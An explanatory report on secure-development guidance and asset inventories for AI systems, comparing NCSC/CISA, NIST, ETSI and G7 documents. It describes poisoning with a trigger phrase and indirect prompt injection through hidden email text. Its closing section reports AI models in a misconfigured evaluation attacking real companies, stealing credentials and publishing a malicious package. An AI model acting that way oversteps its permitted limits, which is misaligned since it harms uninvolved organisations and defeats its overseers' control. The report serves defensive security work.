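# Secure development practices and asset inventories for AI systems

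## Why do AI systems need their own guidance on secure development?

Secure development is the practice of building software so that attackers find few weaknesses in it and gain little from those they do find. It covers a product's whole life, from design to retirement. Since late 2023, cyber security agencies and standards bodies have published several documents that apply the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them assume that a team must know which models, datasets, prompts and other parts it has before it can protect any of them. An asset inventory is the maintained record of those parts, with their owners, locations, versions and dependencies.

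The case for separate guidance on AI systems rests on the components they contain that ordinary software lacks. In other respects they resemble other software: they run on ordinary computers, include much ordinary code and can be compromised with a stolen password.

### The parts of an AI system

An insurer might want an assistant that reads claims as they arrive by email and drafts the replies. Its developers could download an existing model from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. They would then train it further on several years of old claims and replies, known as the training data, instead of writing out rules for handling claims. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's output resembles the examples. A large model has billions of weights, which developers store as files.

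Ordinary code surrounds the model, such as the training scripts and the link to the claims database. A system prompt gives the assistant standing instructions, in plain language, on its tone and limits. A pipeline automates the steps from collecting data to releasing a new version. The serving infrastructure consists of the servers, libraries and interfaces that run the finished model and feed it emails.

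*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists a still wider range of assets worth protecting, including user feedback, documentation, logs and test results. The insurer's logs, for example, are full of customers' claims, and a report on the tests its assistant failed would give an attacker a list of things to try.

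### Where AI departs from ordinary software

Secure development practices for ordinary software are fairly well settled. Developers review code before release, restrict who can change it, keep every version and check the outside libraries they use. In the United States, the standard reference is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its practices aim to reduce the number of vulnerabilities, limit the harm from any that remain, and fix their root causes so that they do not recur. All of these practices rest on the assumption that a program's behaviour comes from source code that some people wrote and other people can read.

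That assumption partly fails for AI. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's extension of the SSDF to AI, describes how the boundary between a system's code and its data blurs. The insurer's model learns a rule about water damage from old letters, so a person who alters those letters changes the assistant's behaviour about as surely as a programmer who edits a program. Booth and colleagues also warn of closed loops between weights, training data and user queries, which an attacker can manipulate. If the insurer retrains its assistant every month on recent correspondence, what customers write has a small influence on how the next version behaves.

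AI models are also harder to review than other software. Developers can version the source code that defines a model's architecture, trace its history and rebuild from it. But Booth and colleagues point out that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and that developers then have trouble tracking everything that went into them. Nobody can check a file of several billion numbers line by line for a planted fault. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The strongest reason for keeping inventories is that inspecting a finished model reveals so little. Reviewers have to rely on a record of how it was made for much of what they could learn from the source code of other software.

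Providers now assemble AI systems from other companies' models, data and remote services, which adds to the risk. NCSC and CISA therefore consider it increasingly out of date to think of responsibility as shared between one provider who builds the system and one user who types into it. The people at the end of the supply chain usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks they have taken on. Ordinary software also has long supply chains, but a company that worries about an open-source library can read the code and compile its own copy. It can rarely do the equivalent with a downloaded model, because it would need the original training data and, for a large model, a great deal of computing power.

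The case for separate guidance can be overstated, because the evidence suggests that AI needs a supplement to existing practice. Booth and colleagues observe that AI systems inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system, and they instruct readers not to use their document without the general framework it extends. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is likewise an addendum to a code for software in general. NCSC and CISA add that security tends to come second when a technology develops quickly, but this is true of any fast-developing technology and supports better discipline more than it supports new rules.

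The intended users of AI-specific guidance seem to want it. When the UK government consulted on its plan for an AI code in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already, so the figures only show support among interested people, and they don't show whether the measures work.

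### Four attacks

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data to change how a model behaves. Suppose someone slips a few hundred forged letters into the insurer's archive, each granting a generous settlement to a claim that contains a certain odd phrase. The model learns to associate the phrase with generous settlements. The code has not changed, and the insurer's tests still pass because none of them contains the phrase. An attacker does not always need access to the archive. NCSC and CISA also count the deliberate corruption of user feedback as poisoning.

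Prompt injection is an attack on the finished system. For example, a claimant could send an ordinary email about a burst pipe and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to attach the previous customer's file to the reply. The assistant receives its standing instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in material the system processes rather than from a person typing to it. Older software is also vulnerable to injection attacks, typically when a program treats text typed into a web form as a database command. Programmers can reliably keep commands and data apart in that software, but they have no equally dependable method for a language model, which takes in both as text. The potential harm depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that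 only drafts letters for a clerk to check is much safer than one that can send them.

Weight theft can be as simple as copying a file. An intruder with an administrator's password can download the insurer's weights and get a working assistant, along with whatever the model has retained from confidential claims. An attacker can also steal a model indirectly, by sending it many queries and using the answers to reconstruct what it does. Securing the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to query the model. NCSC and CISA cite a 2016 paper on this indirect method by Tramèr and colleagues, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

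Opening a malicious model file can compromise the user's computer. Some file formats can hold executable code alongside the weights, and the software that loads the model will run that code. NCSC and CISA point to a public demonstration against TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, in which the attacker hides commands in a "Lambda layer", a part of a model that can contain arbitrary code. An engineer at the insurer who downloads such a file to try it out may give an attacker control of the computer before even using the model.

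These last two attacks are established kinds of attack aimed at new targets, and ordinary precautions such as access controls and isolated test machines offer substantial protection against them. Poisoning and prompt injection are a stronger reason for guidance specific to AI because they exploit the way machine learning itself works. ETSI names both in explaining why AI security deserves special attention.

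### Four terms for keeping records

The guidance uses a few terms to describe and check components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as a nested, machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software and the relationships between them. A cryptographic hash is a short value that a standard algorithm computes from a file and that changes if the file does. A digital signature shows which key holder vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. Provenance is the record of where something came from and what people did to it. For a dataset, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) includes the original sources, the collection method, and the cleaning and labelling steps.

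Hashes and signatures don't show whether a model was trained on poisoned data. If the forged letters reached the insurer's archive before training, the poisoned model will still have a valid hash, and the insurer may sign it in good faith. The hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The insurer can trace the problem back to the letters only if someone kept a provenance record.

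### The documents and their legal force

NCSC and CISA published their guidelines in November 2023. CISA announced them as a joint product of 23 organisations, including the national cyber agencies of Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, and described them as "suggestions and mitigations". Several companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contributed to the text. The guidelines apply to every kind of machine-learning system, including small ones.

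NIST's document followed in July 2024 and has a narrower subject. A US executive order of October 2023 had asked the institute for a companion to the SSDF that dealt with generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models whose abilities could threaten security if misused. Booth and colleagues cover the development of models and their integration into other software, but not deployment or operation. They describe the document as a starting point that each organisation should adapt to its own risks, and explicitly not as a checklist.

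The UK government published its code on 31 January 2025, intending to turn it into an international standard through ETSI. In April, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 separately trackable items. After a three-month approval procedure in the autumn, ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

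Both the code and the standard use the word "shall" throughout, but both are voluntary. The UK government defines "shall" as marking "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so it binds only organisations that have chosen to follow the code. Promotion to European Standard did create an obligation, but only for national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Estonia's standards body, EVS, published its national edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ahead of that deadline. Its catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations, which fits a voluntary standard.

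The most recent of the main documents, published by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in May 2026, deals only with record-keeping. It sets out minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, meaning an SBOM that extends to models, datasets and other AI components. Germany and Italy led the work, which built on a shorter concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, released in June 2025 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its partners. The group states that the elements are not mandatory, but notes that the law in some countries may already require some of the same information. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

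| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner bodies | Advisory |
| July 2024 | SP 800-218A, the AI extension of the SSDF | NIST (Booth and colleagues) | Guideline; voluntary outside government |
| January 2025 | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | Voluntary |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI | Voluntary technical specification |
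| December 2025 | EN 304 223, successor to TS 104 223 | ETSI | Voluntary for companies; national standards bodies must adopt it |
| May 2026 | Minimum elements for an SBOM for AI | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, with the European Commission | Not mandatory |

The six documents show some consensus among many governments, but they are closely related. The trade association techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the European Standard builds on the UK code and the 2023 guidelines, and that the UK government plans to revise its code to match the standard. Much of the code's wording appears unchanged in the standard. ETSI's definition of end-users even refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code", a phrase that makes sense only in the British original. NIST's document derives from the SSDF instead, but NCSC and CISA had also aligned their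 guidelines with that framework, and both agencies worked on the G7 text. When several of these documents recommend the same measure, their agreement is therefore better treated as one considered judgement endorsed by many agencies than as several independent findings.

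## What does the guidance ask for at each stage of a system's life?

The 2023 guidelines and the European Standard EN 304 223 both cover an AI system's whole life, and they agree on most of what a team should do. The NCSC and CISA guidelines use four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They describe good practice as if the reader had already adopted it, as in "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI." The ETSI standard adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life and divides its 13 principles among the five. In its provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

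Nine of the 13 principles fall under design and development, partly because ETSI moved several topics there from deployment.

| Topic | Place in the 2023 guidelines | Place in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | One of many design considerations | Separate principle under design |
| Securing the infrastructure | Deployment | Development |
| Security testing before release | Deployment | Development |
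| Incident plans | Deployment | Development |
| Technical debt | Development | No provision |
| Disposal | A remark under development | Separate phase |

### Who has to act

The NCSC and CISA guidance is for providers of AI systems, who may have built them from scratch or on top of other companies' tools. ETSI divides the work among three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity.

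One organisation can hold several roles. An insurer that trains a downloaded model on its old claims and runs the resulting assistant itself is both developer and system operator, and its department in charge of the claims archive is a data custodian. If the insurer bought a finished assistant from a software firm, the firm would be the developer. The insurer would still be the system operator and the custodian of any letters it lent the firm for training.

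The custodian's main task is to ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data. A custodian might object, for example, to letting the public query a model trained on medical claims. Developers should then verify that the finished system contains the controls the custodian specified.

End-users, such as the insurer's clerks, and "affected entities" mostly receive information and support. ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". The wording is probably a drafting slip, because a later provision recommends helping them limit the damage from a security incident.

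### Design

The first decision is whether to use AI at all. A system without a model has no weights to steal and no training data to poison. NCSC and CISA expect a team to decide this before it chooses between training a model, adapting an existing one and calling one through an API. ETSI requires a written assessment of the problem, the AI security risks and the ways to reduce them, but doesn't explicitly ask the team to consider a simpler alternative.

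ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) fills that gap with examples of how to meet each provision of the technical specification that preceded the standard. It advises a team that wants a chatbot only for simple summaries to consider a task-specific algorithm, because a large language model adds complexity and risk. The insurer might likewise find that a few templates could answer most of its routine emails.

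The next step is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what harm would follow. NCSC and CISA ask the team to consider harm to users and society as well as the organisation, and to document its decisions. ETSI requires developers and system operators to analyse threats, and recommends that they cover data poisoning and two attacks on privacy, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker studies a model's answers to infer sensitive facts about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether the data included a particular person's record.

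Developers must also manage the risks of abilities that the system doesn't need. The insurer's base model may be able to read images even though the assistant only handles text. Unless the developers block image input, an attacker could try to hide instructions in a photograph of a burst pipe. ETSI requires a new threat review whenever someone adds or changes a setting.

ETSI specifies who must tell whom about the threats that remain after all this work. Suppose the insurer bought its assistant, and the software firm can't reliably stop it from following instructions hidden in emails. The firm must tell the insurer, so that the insurer can add the threat to its own threat model. The insurer must also tell its clerks, and it might respond to the threat by having a clerk approve every reply that carries an attachment. In a similar example in ETSI's guide, the operators of a chatbot that summarises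 documents learn of this weakness and start checking incoming PDFs.

The duty to pass on a warning is weaker than it looks. ETSI says only that the warning "should" include the useful details (a detailed description, the likely impact and recommended actions), so one vague line in a manual would arguably be enough. The duty also covers only threats that developers cannot resolve, and ETSI doesn't explain how to tell those from threats that are merely expensive to resolve. NCSC and CISA put more of the burden on the provider, who should reduce risks wherever possible and warn users about the rest. This seems a better starting point, since the clerks can do least about a flaw in the model.

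Limits on permitted actions are probably the most valuable design measure for a system that can act, because they reduce the harm from any kind of successful attack. NCSC and CISA ask for restrictions on any AI component that can change files or send output to other systems, with separate fail-safes if necessary. ETSI requires developers and system operators to grant only the permissions that the system needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. ETSI's guide proposes listing every connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. It also recommends checking what would happen if the system used its functions in the wrong order. In the insurer's case, permission to read claims and permission to send email each look harmless, but together they let the assistant email a customer's file to a stranger.

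Human oversight is another way to limit a system's actions. Most of ETSI's provisions on it are recommendations, but a team that relies on oversight to control a risk must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. In ETSI's guide, the degree of control depends on the stakes. A chatbot may book appointments on its own if a person can cancel them, but an operator should approve any personalised package before the chatbot offers it to a customer. The guide also warns against screens that train people to click an approve button without thinking, which is a danger for a clerk who has two hundred replies to check in a morning.

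### Development

During development, a team should track its assets, vet its suppliers and document how it made the system, according to both documents. ETSI recommends that this documentation include a log of every change to the system prompt, and its guide suggests recording the date, the person and the nature of the change. The guide also suggests an alert for edits to prompts that enforce safety limits. Changing a single sentence in the insurer's system prompt could alter what the assistant offers thousands of customers, and a review process designed for code might miss it.

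The standard covers infrastructure security at this stage, while the guidelines place it under deployment, though NCSC and CISA apply their advice to the infrastructure in every part of the life cycle, including research. The earlier placement makes sense because the insurer gathers years of confidential letters in one place as soon as it prepares to train, months before any customer uses the assistant. ETSI requires separate environments for development and tuning, and prohibits moving non-public training data out of the training and development environments. NIST's companion document covers the protection of these assets in more detail. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI also released a specification in June 2026 for the computing platforms that train and run models.

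ETSI's requirements for the development stage also include an incident management plan, a recovery plan and a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Writing the recovery plan this early helps because a team that waits until after an attack may find that it never saved a usable version to restore.

Technical debt is the only development topic in the guidelines that the standard doesn't cover. It means shortcuts that save time now but create more work later, such as an undocumented script that one engineer wrote to clean the insurer's letters. NCSC and CISA expect high levels of it in AI because development cycles are fast and there are few well-established protocols. The omission is understandable in a list of checkable requirements, since there is no agreed way to measure technical debt, but readers of the standard lose a useful warning about how AI teams tend to work.

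Testing is the last step before release. NCSC and CISA tell providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. ETSI says developers must assess the security of everything they release, and system operators must test again before deployment, with the developers' support. The second test is worthwhile because a software firm may have tested its assistant on sample emails, while an insurer is about to connect it to a live claims database.

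ETSI only recommends that both parties use independent testers and that developers share their findings. ETSI's guide recommends basing the tests on the threat model. If the threat model for a chatbot lists hidden instructions in uploaded PDFs as a danger, the team tests for them and adds that test to the annual penetration test, a simulated break-in. For a small organisation, the guide suggests a light internal exercise with help from experts in the open-source community.

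### Deployment

The standard puts infrastructure and testing in earlier phases, so its deployment phase contains a single principle, on communication with users. System operators must explain where and how they use and store users' data, including any use for retraining. They must also give guidance on appropriate use that covers the system's limits and likely failures, and announce security-relevant updates. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers and operators help users during and after an incident, under terms agreed in their contracts.

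NCSC and CISA ask for more than the standard does at this stage. Ideally, they want the most secure setting to be the only option. Where users need a choice, the default should be broadly secure against common threats, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. The standard has no provision on defaults, which seems a real loss because secure defaults protect even users who don't read the guidance. For example, an assistant that arrives with email sending switched off protects an insurer whose staff never open the manual.

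In their guidelines, NCSC and CISA also want providers to supply high-quality audit logs and other security features at no extra charge, so that customers can investigate incidents. ETSI doesn't mention cost here.

### Operation and maintenance

Once a system is live, its logs are often the only evidence of an attack. NCSC and CISA advise providers to record inputs such as queries and prompts, within the limits of privacy law, so they can investigate misuse and repair the damage. Both agencies also suggest looking for inputs designed to mislead the model. ETSI requires system operators to log "system and user actions" and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour.

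The advice on logging conflicts with the protection of personal data. ETSI's guide tells chatbot operators to record details such as the time, session and response time, but to avoid storing full prompts or answers unless they are anonymous or needed for troubleshooting. That protects customers but could defeat an investigation. If a claimant hides an instruction in an email, a log of times and session numbers will show that the assistant replied, but little about why. The insurer could still find the instruction in its mail archive. A company whose chatbot takes questions through a website may have no other copy, and would have to decide in advance which prompts to keep and for how long.

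Monitoring should also detect slow changes. A model's performance can decline without any attack because conditions have changed since its training data was collected, which is called data drift. NCSC and CISA want teams to be able to identify both drift and intrusions. ETSI recommends monitoring performance over time and, where it would help, the model's internal states. An insurer that rents its model through an API usually cannot see those states, which is why the chatbot team in ETSI's guide takes no action on this point.

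Both documents recommend treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests, because a small change to data, model or prompt can alter behaviour unintentionally. If the insurer's supplier replaces the underlying model, last year's tests show little about how the assistant now handles hidden instructions. In the standard, the whole provision is a "should", not a requirement. Neither document defines "major", but ETSI's guide gives two examples: a chatbot team that moves to a new major version of its language model, and a fraud-detection company that retrains substantially on new datasets. The insurer's monthly retraining on recent letters is harder to classify.

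This advice conflicts with the NCSC and CISA recommendation to include automated updates by default in every product, which is meant to keep attackers from exploiting unpatched software. To address the conflict, they ask providers to offer preview access and versioned APIs, which let customers try a new model before they depend on it. ETSI recommends the same help for system operators, who must tell end-users before updating a model. In ETSI's examples, users get at least a month's notice and a month to test. That is reasonable for a new model but far too slow for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so a team needs a separate process for each.

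### End of life

NCSC and CISA mention decommissioning once, in brackets, in their paragraph on technical debt. ETSI gives disposal its own phase, with one principle and two requirements under it. A developer or system operator that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must involve the data custodians and dispose of the assets securely. A developer or system operator that shuts a system down must involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details".

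The requirement for shutdowns doesn't mention the model weights, although they may retain passages from confidential claims. In the fraud-detection example in ETSI's guide, the company does delete its weights, along with its historical transactions and configurations, and the custodians ensure that this complies with financial and privacy rules. For a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the guide lists conversation logs, prompts and settings. The custodians should also verify the deletion of any data sent to the provider for fine-tuning, though the insurer would probably have to accept the provider's word for this.

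Secure deletion also conflicts with good record-keeping. The insurer keeps backups to restore a trusted version and logs to investigate old incidents. Both may contain the material it now has to delete, so somebody must decide which copies to keep and for how long. ETSI's guide asks the developer of an openly released model to delete its datasets, intermediate versions and unreleased models, but the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

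### What industry guidance adds

Companies and professional communities publish their own frameworks, which tend to start from threats instead of stages. Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a public version of the framework it uses internally. A later paper from Google (2025) describes the SAIF Risk Map, which divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. The map lists 15 risks, where each arises in the system, and the controls for each. An engineer worried about someone reconstructing the insurer's model can look up that risk and find measures against it, whereas in the standard the relevant provisions are spread across several principles.

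The OWASP AI Exchange, from the Open Web Application Security Project, has a similar catalogue of threats and countermeasures. ETSI's guide uses it mainly for conventional machine learning, such as fraud detection, and uses a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, for chatbots. The guide also suggests that smaller organisations brief their staff when a new edition of the Top 10 comes out.

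Google (2025) goes further on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and recommends combining fixed controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. At the insurer, a fixed control might block every email to an address outside the customer's file, whatever the assistant decides. A reasoning-based defence might be a second model that reads each draft and flags anything odd. The fixed control is predictable but crude. The second model can catch problems the rules don't cover, but an attacker may be able to fool it too, so it makes sense to use both.

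These frameworks mainly help readers find a control for a particular threat more quickly. They don't provide independent support for the official documents. ETSI cites the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and SAIF under three, and Google calls SAIF an "umbrella framework" whose parts map to other guidance, including the 2023 guidelines.

### Outcomes without thresholds

Neither document gives a team much help in judging whether it has done enough. NCSC and CISA repeatedly ask for "appropriate" checks and controls. ETSI gives query rate limits as an example of how to protect an API, but no figure. System operators choose their controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk. ETSI's guide allows "regularly" to mean anything from continuously for high risks to annually for low ones. One insurer could test its assistant for an afternoon and another could hire a red team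 for a month, and both could report that they had carried out a security assessment, so a customer would learn very little from comparing the two reports.

ETSI tightened some of the language when it turned its technical specification into a European Standard. Developers who offer an API had to apply "appropriate controls" under the specification. They now have to apply "controls", but ETSI has not replaced "appropriate" with anything more precise.

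At least one requirement is too strict if read literally. ETSI requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", with no qualification. That would rule out most assistants built on language models, since nobody has a dependable defence against prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges in a later provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, so readers have to decide for themselves how much resistance is enough.

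Defenders of this approach usually argue that the documents cover very different systems. A query limit low enough to stop someone from copying a chatbot could also stop a bank from screening its daily payments. A fixed number would also go out of date quickly. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, likewise argues for basing measures on a risk assessment.

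ETSI took the same approach in its standard for consumer devices such as connected cameras. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, that standard focuses on outcomes so that manufacturers can choose suitable solutions, and a separate specification sets out how to test for them. ETSI has planned a similar companion for EN 304 223. The precedent is encouraging, but AI is harder to assess because no test can establish that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried yet, whereas an assessor can quickly check whether a camera has an easily guessed password.

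The defence is more convincing for technical controls than for procedures. A sensible query limit depends on the system, but a minimum period for keeping logs or a deadline for patching a critical flaw could apply quite widely. ETSI's guide gives such figures in its chatbot example, where the team patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days, and keeps its logs of chat details for a year. Teams can meet the provisions in other ways. In places the guide leaves the number blank, as when it recommends a limit of "X requests per minute per user" for the provider of a large model.

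Curry and Chuvakin (2025) report in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* that customers also asked Google for more detail on how to put SAIF into practice. The resulting paper is a technical roadmap for Google's own cloud, so customers of other cloud providers would have to adapt it. ETSI (2026) has announced another report that will apply the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

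### A worked example

ETSI's guide applies the provisions to four imaginary cases: a chatbot, a fraud-detection service, a large commercial model and a small openly available one. The fraud-detection case best shows how general provisions become specific tasks. In it, a mid-size software company trains an openly available classification model on additional data and hosts it as a service that identifies fraudulent transactions.

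At the design stage, the company considers how well its customers need to understand the system's decisions. If transparency is a requirement, the guide favours a gradient boosting model, which typically combines many small decision trees, over a deep neural network that is harder to explain. The threat model covers the development environment, where an attacker might poison data or tamper with the model. It also covers the live service, where criminals may disguise fraudulent payments as normal ones (evasion). The company gives poisoning and evasion high priority because missed fraud is costly.

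Before release, testers attack the model with fabricated transactions. They find that it catches fewer disguised payments when the money goes to a vendor the customer has used legitimately before. The company tells the system operators about this, and they could then add a separate check for such payments. This warning is much more useful than a general statement that the model may make mistakes.

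The company also has to decide how much the system should reveal. Human reviewers see which factors led to each decision so they can overrule it. For other outputs, the guide suggests replacing exact scores with broad risk levels, because a criminal who saw exact scores might work out how to stay below the limit. The company therefore needs a detailed view for reviewers, which it has to keep secure, and a less detailed one for everyone else.

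Once the model is in use, the company tracks how much weight it gives to factors such as location. A sudden drop in the weight given to location might mean that criminals have begun to hide where they are. A 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an incident investigation. The guide describes how the team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier version of the model. The team then notifies the other teams and adds stronger checks on new data.

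Engineers can implement the 20% trigger more directly than the provision on incident plans. But the guide doesn't state a baseline or a period, and fraud may well rise by a fifth in a busy shopping season without any attack on the model. The trigger also responds only to increases, whereas someone who poisons a fraud detector will usually want it to miss fraud, which would make the signals fall. The company would be more likely to notice this by measuring the model's accuracy on cases that investigators have confirmed, and the guide also recommends monitoring accuracy. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the poisoning.

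When ETSI announced the original specification, it promised an implementation guide with case studies from a variety of settings. The published guide contains invented scenarios instead, with no data on how well the recommended measures work. Developers can use it to plan their work, but it doesn't explain how to verify that a team has met each provision, so an outside assessor would need other criteria to judge the result.

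## How should a team protect the data, weights and pipelines it trains with?

NIST's companion to the SSDF goes further than the ETSI standard on protecting the datasets, weights and pipelines that produce a model. Incidents and experiments from 2026 partly test NIST's advice. They strongly support separating environments but suggest that screening training data is a weaker defence than NIST's priorities imply.

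### How the NIST profile works

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson) describes general practices that a team adds to whatever development process it already uses. It sorts them into four groups: preparing the organisation (PO), protecting the software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice contains numbered tasks, so PO.5.1 is the first task under the fifth practice for preparing the organisation.

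Booth and colleagues adapted this framework into what NIST calls a community profile, a version for one field. They kept the existing tasks, added several for AI and gave every task a priority. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks help but generally matter no more than most others. Organisations should treat these ratings as a starting point for their own.

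| Task | Subject | Origin | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.1 | Separating and protecting environments | SSDF | High |
| PO.5.3 | Continuous monitoring of development environments | New in the profile | High |
| PS.1.1 | Restricting access to code, which here includes weights, pipelines and reward models | SSDF | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protecting training and testing data | New in the profile | High |
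| PS.1.3 | Protecting weights and configuration parameters | New in the profile | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analysing data for poisoning and tampering | New in the profile | High |
| PW.3.2 | Tracking where data came from | New in the profile | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Adding hostile examples to training and testing data | New in the profile | Medium |

Under most tasks, Booth and colleagues list items specific to AI. A recommendation (R) is something an organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should consider doing, and a note (N) gives background. For example, allowing staff only indirect access to model weights is a recommendation, while preventing all human access to them is a consideration.

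The profile leaves out deployment, operation and most data governance. The insurer would find advice on protecting its archive of letters during training, but not on whether it may lawfully use the letters. The profile does partly cover operation, because it recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, most of which arise there. Booth and colleagues also describe what to do without explaining how. NIST was considering a column of examples for a later edition, so for now each team has to work out its own methods.

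### The state of the revisions

NIST is revising the framework that underlies the AI profile. It published the first public draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In May 2026, NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final. The profile supplements version 1.1, so a team that moves to a later version will need to check that the task numbers still match.

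Two newer NIST projects cover some of the same topics. One, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), applies NIST's general cyber risk management framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

The other project may prove more useful to developers. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST (2025) suggested mapping the catalogue to the practices in the AI profile, so that organisations could build on controls they already run. In October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026, but no finished overlay. The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists the overlay for AI developers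 fourth in a series of five.

The two titles differ because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Recent US documents therefore use "SI" for ordinary AI systems. One is a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, focused on agents, that NIST (2026) released on 9 November for comment until 18 December. Because so much is still in draft, the 2024 profile remains NIST's main finished guidance on secure model development.

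### Separating environments

Task PO.5.1 is to separate and protect each environment involved in development. This is meant to stop an intruder who gets into a weakly protected machine from moving on to a more valuable one. Suppose a data scientist at the insurer tries out a new library that contains malware. If the research machine can reach the claims archive and the training pipeline, the intruder can copy the letters and tamper with the next version of the assistant. Otherwise, the intruder has access only to the research machine.

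The insurer could give research, training, testing and live service separate networks and accounts, and let researchers experiment on invented letters. Booth and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access it needs (least privilege), both for pipelines and for model registries, which store a team's model versions. The pipeline's account could then read the archive but not change it, and add a model to the registry but not overwrite an old one. Booth and colleagues also recommend scanning every environment for passwords and keys in plain text, because a password left in a script can let someone get around the separation.

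In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were not properly separated from the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had noticed.

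Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

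Nobody noticed the incidents until late July, about six months after the earliest one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't detected the intrusions either. The first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a random check of one run in a hundred would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

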